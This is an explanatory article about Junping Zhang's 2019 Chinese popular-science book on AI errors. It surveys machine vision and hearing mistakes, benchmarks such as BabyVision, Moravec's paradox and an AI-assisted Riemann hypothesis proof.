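# Junping Zhang's 《爱犯错的智能体》: a popular-science book on the errors of intelligent systems

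## What is the book, what does it claim, and how was it received?

《爱犯错的智能体》, roughly "Intelligent Agents That Tend to Err", is a Chinese popular-science book about artificial intelligence and its shortcomings by Junping Zhang (张军平), a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai. Tsinghua University Press published it in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT appeared. Zhang's academic profile page on X-MOL, *张军平*, also lists an English title, *Errors Favor Intelligent Beings*. Searches found no publisher's description, contents list, preface, page count, independent reviews, reader ratings or reprints. The evidence for what Zhang argued is therefore mostly indirect: the two titles, a remark in the foreword to a later book, and the circumstances in which Zhang started writing for the public.

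### How Zhang came to write it

Much of Zhang's research is on machine perception. X-MOL lists Zhang's fields as machine learning, image processing, biometric identification, intelligent transport and weather forecasting. Its list of more than a hundred papers includes work on counting people in crowds, detecting fleeting facial expressions and simulating how a face ages. In the year the book came out, Fudan University's *A Breakthrough in Biometrics Authentication* (2019) announced GaitSet, a method for recognising people by their walk. Zhang developed it with Jianfeng Feng, a Fudan specialist in brain-inspired computing.

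Zhang's popular writing began a year earlier, more or less by accident, according to *做科普、当博主，“斜杠”教授不走寻常路* (2026), a profile in Fudan University's newspaper. In 2018 a reporter from *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) asked Zhang to explain generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of programs that train against each other. For example, one produces fake pictures while the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves because the other does. Zhang compared them to Zhou Botong, a character in a well-known martial-arts novel who makes his left hand fight his right. The article was well received, and Zhang followed it with an essay titled "Deep learning, you are that 116-year-old granny" on ScienceNet (科学网), a Chinese science news and blogging site. Zhang argued that someone who lives to 116 need not have followed the usual rules, and that deep learning need not follow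 them either, so long as somebody finds a powerful enough model. The comparison could also be used against deep learning, since copying one person who reached 116 doesn't teach anyone how to live that long. ScienceNet put the essay at the top of its front page.

《爱犯错的智能体》 is the first in the profile's list of books that followed Zhang's ScienceNet essays. The profile does not establish whether the book's chapters began as those essays. According to the profile, Zhang has since kept to writing in plain language about current news, what people overlook and what they get wrong. As research, he once registered as a ride-hailing driver to find out how the platform's software assigns jobs and plans routes.

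### The enthusiasm after 2016

Zhang was writing for a public that had recently heard a lot about AI. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and deep learning, the technique behind it, suddenly drew wide attention. That autumn, the Taiwanese magazine 數理人文 pointed out that people had already been using deep learning for years when they spoke to a phone assistant or let Facebook find the faces in a photograph.

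In mainland China, the state and large companies took up AI together. According to the front matter of a textbook in a series organised by the China Association for Science and Technology (中国科协, 2018), government guidance and corporate strategy had built an AI industry from nothing, and it was now short of people. The industry ministry expected demand for AI staff to peak over the following three years, and a 2017 plan from three ministries ranked next-generation information technology first among ten manufacturing fields in need of workers. The front matter was written to sell the textbook, so it may exaggerate the state of the industry, but it is good evidence of how official bodies talked about AI in 2018.

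By late 2017, some researchers in the field were complaining that publicity and policy had run ahead of understanding, and that the media were giving scientists grand titles they had never asked for. Chai Hongfeng (柴洪峰, 2025), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, blames the field's earlier slumps mostly on researchers who overestimated how far and how fast their methods would go. A book with "error" in its title was an obvious corrective to offer in 2019, and it is a reasonable guess that Zhang meant it as one.

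### How a neural network learns, and where error comes in

The programs behind the excitement were neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules that a person wrote, as in an ordinary program. The explanation in 數理人文 starts with the function, which turns an input into an output. A Go program needs a function that takes the position of every stone on the board and returns the next move, and a photo-labelling program needs one that takes a picture and returns the name of the object in it. These functions are too complicated for anyone to write out, so people supply a large family of candidate functions and use examples to define what makes one better than another. The machine searches the family for the best.

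In symbols, the family is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers. The examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its correct answer. L measures the size of the mistake on one example, and training adjusts θ to make the sum of L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over all examples as small as possible.

This means the system can make errors even when it is programmed carefully. The training examples constrain the function only at their own inputs. For an input unlike any of them, the output depends on which family of functions the designers chose and on how the search went, and it can be badly wrong even when the total error over the training examples is close to zero. More and better examples reduce this problem but can't eliminate it if new situations keep arising.

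### Machines only, or people too?

智能体 is the usual Chinese translation of "agent" as AI textbooks use the word. *智能体基础* ("Agent basics"), a chapter in a later Tsinghua University Press book, takes its definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose AI textbook is widely used: an agent is an entity that perceives its environment and affects it by acting. This definition includes people and animals as well as machines such as self-driving cars.

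The English title fits this wide sense. "Beings" is a more natural word for people and animals than for programs, and the whole phrase amounts to a general claim that intelligent things are especially prone to error. Chai's remark, however, suggests a book about machines. In the foreword to Zhang's 2025 book, Chai credits the 2019 book, together with a short history of AI that Zhang wrote after it, with explaining the history and shortcomings of artificial intelligence. Both descriptions would be accurate if Zhang used human mistakes to explain artificial ones, which seems plausible because a popular book need not keep to a single subject.

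 The titles and the foreword leave the point open, with the balance somewhat in favour of including people.

If the book claims that AI has certain defects, its claim weakens each time engineers repair one, and a list from 2019 would be much shorter by now. If it claims that intelligence and error go together, better machines do not refute it, just as a clever person's mistakes do not refute their cleverness. The general claim also has support that does not depend on Zhang's text. A pocket calculator hardly ever errs, because its task requires no guessing. An agent that acts on partial information has to guess, and a way of guessing that works well in familiar conditions will sometimes fail in strange ones.

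The general claim may be too hard to disprove, because almost everything errs occasionally. It can be tested only if it predicts which errors will occur and when. Even if people and machines both err, it doesn't follow that they err for the same reason. A person who misjudges the length of a line and a network that mislabels a photograph may be making unrelated mistakes, and only comparing particular mistakes can show whether they share a cause.

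### What the title suggests to a reader in 2026

Since 2019 the word 智能体 has spread beyond textbooks. The China Science Writers Association's *2025 年度十大科普热词* (中国科普作家协会, 2025) lists it among the ten popular-science terms of the year, along with 大模型, "large model". The two terms are related because the agents people now have in mind are mostly programs that run on large language models.

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Zhao Yutong (赵宇彤, 2026) describes the same two stages for newspaper readers in *聪明的AI，会像司马光一样“砸缸”吗？* and adds that the output reflects statistical associations in the data. This is a true description of how the models learn, but it does not by itself limit what they can do.

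The best-known error of these models is hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the input. Su Hao (苏昊, 2026), in *苏昊：物理智能的使命，是把人还给人*, attributes it largely to the lack of a body. People first experience the physical world and then compress that experience into language, whereas a model learns from the language alone. It can describe a cup shattering on the floor without ever having held one. Su heads a Fudan institute for physical intelligence, so this explanation favours the institute's own line of work. It also covers only part of the problem. When a model misreports a document it has just received, the mistake is about text, and physical experience would not prevent it. A simpler explanation for both cases is that training for prediction favours plausible continuations, which are not always true.

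Agents, in the newer sense, are partly a response to such failures. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) describes programs that act, check the result and try again, consult databases and other models, and remember what worked so as not to repeat mistakes. Zhang now uses the word this way too. In a September 2026 talk, reported in Yicai's *复旦大学教授张军平：AI时代人类需守住三种能力* (第一财经, 2026), Zhang spoke of ordinary people building their own 智能体 with instructions in everyday language. Someone who sees the 2019 title today will probably take it for a complaint about these products, none of which existed when Zhang chose it.

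Writers disagree about whether AI should be called a tool or a 智能体. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2024), in *人工智能科普及其问题*, argues that popular science in China should stop presenting AI as a tool and present it as a 智能体, which the English abstract renders as "intelligent entity". Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at Renmin University whom Zhao quotes, holds that AI is still a tool and does not even amount to an assistant, because a child who has to learn something asks what it is for, while an AI just learns it. But the textbook definition does not require motives, and a program that reads a web page, acts on it and corrects its course does perceive and act.

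### Reception

In the foreword to a different book by Zhang, the senior engineer Chai writes that 《爱犯错的智能体》 and the short history did a good job of explaining their subject. *Hunan Daily* printed the foreword in August 2025 on a page recommending books from Hunan publishers. This friendly, one-sentence comment on both books doesn't show what a critical reader thought of either.

The later book, 《人工智能的边界》 ("The Bounds of Artificial Intelligence"), was one of the China Good Books (中国好书) of 2025. According to the Fudan profile, it was the first popular-science book on AI to win that honour, so the 2019 book had not won it earlier. The profile is mainly about the newer book and does not cover other awards for the earlier ones.

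The origin of Zhang's 2025 book hints at the standing of 《爱犯错的智能体》. When large models became a worldwide craze in 2023, Hunan Science and Technology Press asked Zhang for a book on the uses of AI, as a companion to the short history. Zhang thought a book on uses alone would be too slight and proposed covering what AI can and cannot do. The publisher's request built on the short history, and Zhang himself brought the subject back to AI's limits.

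## Which errors of seeing and hearing does the book describe, and do machines still make them?

Searches found no text from the book's chapters, so it is unclear which errors of seeing and hearing Zhang describes, or whether they include adversarial examples. Zhang's 2018 newspaper article doesn't help with adversarial examples, because it discusses generative adversarial networks, which are something different. Machines still make visual errors that hardly any adult would make, but they made far fewer of them in 2026, partly because developers let models write small programs to examine a picture.

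### Illusions in people

A perceptual illusion is a regular mismatch between what a person sees or hears and what is physically there. For example, the inside of a face mask curves away from the viewer, but from a few steps back most people see an ordinary face bulging towards them, even when they know the mask is hollow. The usual explanation is that either shape could produce the image reaching the eye, depending on where the light comes from. Nearly every face a person has ever seen bulges outwards, so the visual system settles on that shape, a guess that is almost always right but fails for the mask.

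A neural network also relies on whatever was common in its training examples, but this similarity is too loose to show that illusions explain machine errors. Often the two can't be compared. A network that only names objects doesn't report depth, for example, so the mask illusion doesn't apply to it. If people and machines erred for the same reason, they should at least rely on the same parts of a picture and find the same tasks hard, and researchers have measured both.

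### Which parts of a picture matter

*Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures* (2025), by Thomas Serre, a vision scientist at Brown University, begins with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into a thousand categories. By his group's rough count, 14% of 367 networks scored within the human range and 4% scored above it, but a network can match human scores using a different method.

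The group built an online game called ClickMe to find out which parts of a photograph people need to recognise what it shows. A player sees a picture with its label and paints over the parts that would best help a partner recognise it. These parts gradually appear on the partner's blank screen, and the player earns more points the sooner the partner identifies the picture. About 12,000 people played the first version and produced half a million maps of the parts they chose. They mostly painted the eyes, noses and mouths of animals, and the wheels and front grilles of vehicles.

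People may not themselves use the spots they point out to a partner. To check this, the group briefly showed other people only the most-painted spots. These viewers recognised the objects reliably from 1% to 4% of the pixels, but needed at least ten times as many when the pixels were chosen at random.

The group mapped what each network was sensitive to by computing a derivative for every pixel in the picture. If s is the network's score for the correct label and xᵢ is the value of pixel i, then ∂s/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The networks' maps were scattered and often covered the background more than the object. Serre then correlated them with the human maps. More accurate networks matched people better up to a point, but among the most accurate ones, the match got worse as accuracy rose.

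This is fairly strong evidence against a shared cause, at least for networks that classify photographs. They reach the right answer from different evidence than people do, so there is little reason to expect them to go wrong in the same places. But when the group penalized networks during training for differing from the human maps, the match improved in every type of network they tried, and accuracy rose slightly. Serre therefore blames the training data and tasks more than the networks' design. In a preliminary test on one network, learning to predict the next frame of a video of a turning object also brought its map closer to the human one.

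### Adversarial examples

The same kind of derivative can be used to fool a network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model misjudge it. A person often wouldn't notice the change.

Start with a photograph x that the network labels correctly. Let m(x) be its lead, meaning the score for the right label minus the score for the strongest wrong one. The answer stays right as long as m(x) is above zero. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the network's numbers, θ. An attacker does the reverse, leaving θ alone and adjusting the picture. For a small change δ,

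m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂m/∂xᵢ.

An attacker who can change each value by at most ε does the most damage by moving every value by the full ε in the direction that lowers the lead, so δᵢ = −ε·sign(gᵢ). The lead then falls by about ε Σ|gᵢ|.

The attack works because the sum has so many terms. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, |gᵢ| averages 0.01, and the attacker changes every number by one brightness step of 1/255, each change lowers the lead by only about 0.00004 on average. Together, the changes lower it by about 5.9, enough to overturn a lead of 5. These figures are invented for illustration. The formula is only accurate for small changes, so attackers often take several smaller steps and recalculate gᵢ each time.

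A person looking at the altered photograph sees the same dog, perhaps with a faint grain. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because an attacker can calculate every gᵢ for a network but not for a brain. Nobody knows how easily a similar search would find pictures that fool people. Even so, this picture fools the network and not the person, which makes it the clearest case of a machine error that a human illusion doesn't explain.

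Developers can make the attacks harder by adding attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the training examples. Serre reports that only larger changes fool networks trained this way, but that these changes still fall all over the picture and not on the parts people use. Networks trained on ClickMe maps were less resistant than these networks but more resistant than ordinary ones. The changes that fooled them fell more on the features people rely on, where a person is more likely to notice them. As of early 2025, adversarial examples had become harder to make against specially trained networks, but they still existed.

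### What the camera can see

Serre's group also compared which tasks are hard for people and for networks. They made pictures of three-dimensional scenes containing a camera and a red ball. They used the same pictures to ask which of the two objects is closer to the viewer and whether the camera can see the ball or something blocks its view. The second question requires working out the view from the camera's position. Guessing would be right half the time on either question.

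People got just under 80% on judging which object was closer and almost 90% on the camera question. More than 300 networks did worse on the camera question than on the other. The best networks matched or beat people at judging which object was closer, but none solved the camera question, and most did little better than guessing.

After extra training on the camera question, the best networks matched human accuracy. The group then tested them on a very simple scene with one object in it, moving the camera and the ball step by step so that the ball went from visible to hidden and back. Accuracy fell to chance, although the networks' maps showed that they were sensitive to the camera and the ball. Many vision researchers think that people solve the task by imagining a line from the camera to the ball and checking whether anything blocks it, but the networks had not learned to do this. The result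 is a good reason to be careful with any high score from a model trained on similar questions.

### BabyVision, and how quickly the scores rose

Serre also tried these questions on general chatbots of the Claude 3 generation, which is now old, and they did badly too. In January 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a later generation on visual puzzles like those in children's books.

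They drew up 22 kinds of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, and picked about a hundred sample pictures. They then searched the web for similar pictures and found about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each usable picture, and two experts had to agree on the answer before a question was included. They threw out pictures that depended on reading or cultural knowledge. That left 388 questions about spotting small differences, following lines, picturing solid objects and continuing patterns.

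Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. The gap was much wider on some kinds of puzzle. Adults were always right when counting the blocks in a drawing of a partly hidden stack, while the best model was right about a fifth of the time.

The paper also compares the models with children. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. This evidence is much weaker than the comparison with adults, which covers the full test. The children answered only 20 of the questions, and they all came from one school, with 20 children in each age group.

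One puzzle shows a cup, a newspaper and an apple core, each joined to a coloured bin by a tangled line. Gemini matched the newspaper correctly but swapped the other two because it changed lines at a crossing. Chen and colleagues think that such errors come from turning pictures into words. A curve becomes a list of directions like "left, then down", and at a crossing the list fits more than one path. Their second experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They gave 280 of the puzzles to three models that answer by drawing on the picture, which should help if turning pictures into words is the only problem. The best model got 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. Drawing models may do worse for other reasons, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

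Scores rose fast after January. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reports in its model card of August 2026 that Qwen3.8-27B got 65.7% on BabyVision, against 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size. The new model got 85.6% "with CI", which presumably means with a code interpreter, a tool for running programs. Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) lists results for several models that could use the programming language Python: 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. The best score is within four points of the adults' score.

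With a program, a model can enlarge a corner of the picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or solve a maze by marking every open square that can be reached from the entrance. By Qwen's figures, the tool cut the number of wrong answers from about 133 to about 56 out of 388. How the model got the answer doesn't matter to someone who just wants the answer, but the score without tools is better evidence of what the model itself sees, and the gap in that score is still wide.

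Training on similar puzzles may account for some of the rise. The test came out in January, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 more puzzles of the same kind to study the effect of training on them. Any developer could also collect such puzzles and train on them. Moonshot's card also includes PerceptionBench, the company's own test of basic perception, on which GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 59.7%, Kimi K3 got 58.5% and Fable 5 got 57.2%. The card gives no human score for this test, so the scores may be low partly because the questions are very hard.

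The rise was also uneven. *ResVision* (November 2026) presents a method for resizing pictures and inspecting parts of them without losing the surroundings, and tests it on four models, including Kimi K3. The table compares its results with the January scores, in per cent correct.

| Kind of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January | Four models, November | The same four with the new method |
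|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small differences | 92.3 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| Following lines | 94.6 | 43.4 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| Solid objects | 94.7 | 53.7 | 39.7 | 68.1 |
| Patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 64.1 | 90.4 |

Handling the picture better removed more than half of the mistakes about small differences, so many of them evidently came from the way the picture reached the model. The score for following a line through crossings rose by only about 11 points and is still far below the adult level. These mistakes also mostly recur from one attempt to the next, which mere carelessness would not explain. Over roughly 1,700 questions from several visual tests, Kimi K3 got 408 wrong in all three of its attempts. *ResVision* cut that number to 255.

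Professional charts are a more practical test. Chartography covers survival curves, contour maps and other specialist graphics, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% on it and GPT-6 Astra 71%, up from 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions require expert knowledge as well as accurate vision, so a wrong answer isn't always a visual error. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9% on BabyVision with Python, so a doctor or trader who judged it by those children's puzzles would have trusted it too much with charts.

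Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike those we know. Vision fits this description well. A person who could name a thousand kinds of object better than most people would, unlike some machines, have no trouble following a line to a bin.

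### Hearing

People also mishear in predictable ways. If a cough replaces one speech sound in a recorded sentence, listeners usually hear the whole word and can't tell which sound was missing. Their hearing fills in the sound because the rest of the sentence makes one word so likely.

Many speech recognisers do something similar. They produce a transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece wₜ according to p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, a), its probability given the earlier text and the recording a. When the recording is clear, the choice depends mostly on the sound. When it is noisy or silent, the choice depends more on the earlier text and the patterns of the training data, and the recogniser can hallucinate a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

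Here a human illusion comes closer to explaining the machine's error than it does anywhere in vision, because both the listener and the machine fill a gap with what usually comes next. But a listener restores one sound in a sentence somebody is speaking, and doesn't normally hear whole sentences in silence, as the machine can. We would need error rates on noisy and silent recordings to know whether invented text has become rarer since 2019. An invented sentence is hard to catch because it looks like any other on the page, so the reader has to check it against the recording.

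## Does the book's account of machine reasoning still hold?

Searches turned up no passages from the 2019 book on language, common sense or reasoning, so only the view Zhang has put forward since, in the 2025 book and two Shanghai talks in September 2026, can be tested. That view holds up as a rough guide to what machines do well. Zhang's explanation, the great length of evolution, is much weaker, and the puzzle Zhang used as an illustration may already be out of date.

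### From the 2025 book to the 2026 talks

According to Chai's foreword, 《人工智能的边界》 covers the uses of AI in fifteen basic subjects, then its shortcomings, the jobs it may replace or create, and how people might outwit it. Chai grants that ChatGPT showed how powerful language models are at reasoning. The case for limits, as Chai presents it, was mostly that general AI (a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) was still some way off and that some shortcomings might not be solved soon.

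The talks still cover both uses and limits, as well as jobs, and they add material on agents. *Wenhui Daily* (文汇报, 2026), in *小狗会的题AI却不会，这场讲座让人“放下焦虑”*, reports that Zhang told a public audience that coding tools are turning from aids that complete a line into fully automated research interns, leaving people to state what they want and check the results. Neither newspaper account of the talks includes a forecast for general AI. Zhang may have dropped it, or the reporters may have left it out.

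Although Zhang writes about AI's errors, Zhang is not sceptical about learning from data. In the talk that Yicai covered, Zhang said that the human mind is extremely complex, but that there is no need to describe it with the simple rules people have drawn up over five thousand years of civilisation, because AI can learn more complicated ones. This is close to the 2018 essay about the 116-year-old, in which deep learning did not have to follow the usual rules. The limits that Zhang describes in the talks mostly amount to one observation, that tasks people find hard are easy for machines and the reverse.

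### The pole and the gate

Zhang gave the example of a ten-metre bamboo pole that has to go through a city gate. Large models can do a great deal of mathematics but may get this problem wrong, while a small dog carrying a pole knows to turn it and walk through.

Suppose the gate is 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. The longest straight line across the opening is the diagonal, √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. A solver who compares the 10-metre pole with the 5-metre diagonal concludes that the pole can't pass, but anyone can carry it through by pointing it forwards.

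The solver who compared the pole's length, 10, with the gate's diagonal, 5, mistakenly took for granted that the pole is at right angles to the direction of travel. Let θ be the angle between the pole and the direction of travel. A carrier who walks straight ahead without turning the pole needs room only for its outline as seen from the front. For a thin pole of length L, that outline is L sin θ long. If the pole slants along the gate's diagonal, it fits when 10 sin θ ≤ 5, which means at any angle up to 30°. At θ = 0, the pole points straight ahead and its outline is only as wide as the bamboo is thick.

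Mathematics books make it easy to assume that a pole must stay flat against the doorway. In a problem from the *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese classic about two thousand years old, a pole is 4 feet too long to go through a door sideways, 2 feet too long upright, and exactly right along the diagonal. If the pole is x feet long, then (x − 4)² + (x − 2)² = x², and x is 10. The problem only makes sense under that assumption. A model that has learned from many such exercises could well give the diagonal as its answer when asked about a pole and a gate.

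A man from the state of Lu makes the same mistake in an old Chinese joke. He tries to carry a long pole through a city gate, first upright and then crosswise, and gets stuck both times. An old man says that he is no sage but has seen a lot, and suggests sawing the pole in half, which the man does. The joke comes from the *Xiaolin*, or "Forest of Laughs", which Wang dates to between 184 and 220 and calls China's first joke book (*Xiaolin*, 2024). The collection disappeared during the Song dynasty, and Ming scholars gathered the pieces that other books had quoted (Baccini, *The Forest of Laughs (Xiaolin)*). Wang counts 29 surviving jokes and puts this one among the five most often cited.

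The newspaper doesn't mention the joke, but a long pole at a city gate matches it too closely to be a coincidence. Zhang's example of machine stupidity almost certainly comes from this very old joke about a person's stupidity. The example still supports his point a little, because the joke works only if listeners see the answer at once.

It is unclear whether current models fail the puzzle, because *Wenhui Daily* names no model and no published test on current models turned up. A single correct answer wouldn't prove much either, because any model trained on a lot of Chinese text has probably seen the joke. A better test would change the story so that the carrier has to take a 10-metre pole through a covered passage 3 metres high, which is 4 metres wide before a right-angle turn and 3 metres wide after it. The longest thin pole that can get round the corner while level is (4^(2/3) + 3^(2/3))^(3/2),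 or about 9.87 metres, so the 10-metre pole jams if it is kept level. But if the carrier raises one end to the ceiling, the pole's horizontal length drops to √(10² − 3²), or about 9.54 metres, and it goes round. A model that gets both versions right, over many attempts and with different numbers, is working out the geometry.

The comparison with the dog is also a bit unfair, because the dog has the pole in its mouth and can try again after bumping into the gateposts, while the model has to answer from a sentence without trying anything. The dog should be compared with a robot, or at least a program that can move a simulated pole.

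### An earlier test of common sense

A better-documented test of the same kind of knowledge has a discouraging history for anyone who relies on puzzles. It uses sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader knows that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small." Grammar alone doesn't determine which is meant, so the reader has to know how objects fit into one another.

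The Winograd Schema Challenge, set up in 2011, consisted of such sentences. Its designers held that a machine would need to think "in the full-bodied sense" to pass (Browning and LeCun, 2023, *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*). In 2019, the year Zhang's book came out, language models with some extra training scored above 90%, and the designers later accepted that models had beaten the challenge. The scores alone don't show whether the models had acquired common sense or the test had never required it.

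Xu Chao and Zhou Beihai (徐超、周北海), in *符号主义与联结主义*, compare language models with the older approach of writing out common knowledge as logical rules. They conclude that language models now do better at commonsense reasoning, a field the older approach had long dominated. They are comparing two kinds of program, though, not programs with people. Zhan Weidong (詹卫东, 2026), in *从范式嬗变看语言学与人工智能的融合路径*, still sees a gap between models and people. Models capture human language on its full scale, but they fall short of native speakers on deeper regularities that aren't fully expressed on the surface of texts. Zhan wants linguists to supply data that would close the gap, so even Zhan treats it as something engineers can fix.

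### Why should easy things be hard?

Zhang's observation is known as Moravec's paradox, after the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec noted that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He argued that the brain's machinery for sight and movement evolved over something like a billion years, while abstract thought is recent and people aren't yet very good at it.

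Zhang gives the same reason but cites a longer period. In the talk of 12 September, Zhang said that the Earth has had nearly four billion years of evolution and that AI can't easily imitate the results. That figure overstates how long animals have been evolving the nerves they see and move with, since nervous systems appeared only about 600 million years ago, after roughly 85% of the period had passed.

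Part of this argument is sound. We use skills that evolution shaped long ago without noticing how, so nobody can write down how they keep a full cup level while crossing a room. This was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write the rules themselves, but it is a smaller one for neural networks, which don't require anyone to state the rules.

The other part uses how long evolution took to measure how hard the problem is, and I don't see how that can be right for engineers who search differently.

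 Evolution works by random variation and survival. Sun Changyin (孙长银, 2025), in *“试错”驱动的具身智能学习及进化*, calls the process extremely long and full of waste, though it was the only way organisms could adapt. Technology also used to advance by slow trial and error, Sun argues, but shared data and cooperating algorithms have changed what a trial costs. For example, a developer who runs 4,096 copies of a simulated robot at ten times normal speed collects more than four and a half years of practice in an hour. (The figures are invented, and practice in a simulator transfers imperfectly to a real robot.)

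Flight is the obvious precedent. Life existed for more than three billion years before the first insect flew, while engineers took about a century to get from George Cayley's fixed-wing designs to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Zhang could reply that his word was "imitate", and that no aeroplane can land on a twig as a bird can. That's fair, but most people who want a machine to do a job don't mind if it works differently from an animal.

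The order in which machines acquired their skills doesn't fit the evolutionary explanation well either. Language is far younger than sight, so it should have been among the first skills machines learned. But computers could play a decent game of draughts decades before they could handle language. Sight is very old, yet machines have recently improved at it quickly. The best scores on BabyVision's children's puzzles rose from about 50% to about 90% during 2026, with the help of programming tools.

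The supply of data explains this order better. Su divides knowledge of the physical world into six layers. The lower three concern which objects exist, what state they are in and how they move by themselves. The upper three concern what an object is useful for, what somebody wants to achieve with it, and how to carry out the action, such as tying a shoelace. Online videos show much of what the lower layers cover, but they don't record force or touch. Textbook equations are exact but describe an idealised world. Recordings from real robots include the forces but are scarce. Language models, by contrast, could be trained on text that was already on the internet.

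On this view, robots are behind because hardly anybody has recorded what hands do, and the gap should narrow as people record more, though it may take a long time. Sun Fuchun and colleagues (2025), in *面向物理属性的机器人认知学习*, attribute the difficulty partly to design. They say researchers mostly model a robot as a fixed, one-way mapping from what it observes to what it does, and leave out how perception and action change each other. Su expects the breakthrough to come from pooling knowledge, not from a new design, so Su and Sun's group disagree about what to work on first.

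### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Proving the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is an extreme case of a task that people find hard. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that month, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026).

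A machine helped settle a question that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, while tying shoelaces remains a research problem. Although this contrast seems to fit Zhang's paradox, "easy for machines" is a strange description of a theorem that no machine could prove for the first seventy years of AI. For most of that time it was hard for both people and machines. The paradox concerns tasks on which people and machines differ. It doesn't cover tasks that are hard for both, as this one was until recently, or easy for both, such as reading a clearly printed word, so nobody could have used it in 2019 to predict the proof.

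Zhang's own, more specific version is that once people can standardise a task that involves learning and turn it into a procedure, AI can do it better than they can. Checking a Lean proof is certainly a procedure, but finding one isn't, because otherwise some mathematician would have followed that procedure long ago.

Zhang said that AI does well on standardised tasks, not that it does well *only* on those, so the proof doesn't refute him. But a listener whose work is intellectual and follows no fixed procedure could easily conclude from the talk that the work is safe, and the proof weakens that conclusion. Given the proof, it seems more useful to ask whether a machine can check the result of the work, since a model can then test its attempts even when nobody knows how to reach the result.

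Alpöge's part in the work complicates the comparison. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician working with a model that was ahead by the end, not evidence that the model would have got there alone.

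### "Still a statistical result"

Zhang also told the September conference that AI's output is still essentially a statistical result. Taken literally, this is true of a language model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program picks one.

A model can do more than repeat what is common in its training data, although people often take the phrase to mean that it can't. The Riemann proof shows this, because there was no proof in the data to repeat. Zhang's favourite example supports this too. In the second game against Lee Sedol, professionals took AlphaGo's 37th move for a blunder, but Zhang told the Shanghai audience that it was a brilliant move found nowhere in thousands of years of human games. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. It started from statistics about human play and then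 searched for something better.

A statistical process can produce a long argument that is correct at every step if a checker rejects its mistakes. This answers a stronger objection, that a method based on probabilities can't be relied on for long arguments. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets a thousand steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With a checker that rejects every wrong step and lets the model try again, each step takes 1/0.99 attempts on average, so the model completes all thousand steps correctly in about 1,010 attempts. Real proofs are harder than this, because a valid step may lead nowhere and the model has to choose which ones are worth taking.

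Zhang Liying's (张立英) *大语言模型推理机制探索* comes close to this position from philosophy. It describes a model's reasoning as pattern matching, built up from how often pieces of language occur together, and human reasoning as working down from rules and meanings. The paper still counts the model's process as a kind of reasoning, and one of its suggestions for improving it is to add external standards for judging each inference, of which Lean is an example.

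In context, though, Junping Zhang was arguing that statistical output can't reflect individuality, and that people should therefore cultivate a view of their own. A proof is poor evidence about individuality, since its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. Zhang's inference is still doubtful, because the probabilities depend on the preceding text, which can include a long sample of one person's writing. Nothing in the mathematics forces the result towards the average. Models may well write blandly by default, but that comes from how developers train them and how people prompt them.

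### Does a model need a body?

In a July 2026 speech, Su instead traces hallucination to models' lack of a body. Su compares language to a shadow that the world casts, and argues that models have studied only the shadow and so cannot tell when they produce something false. Su's proposed cure is for models to test their predictions by acting in the physical world, and to correct them when they turn out wrong.

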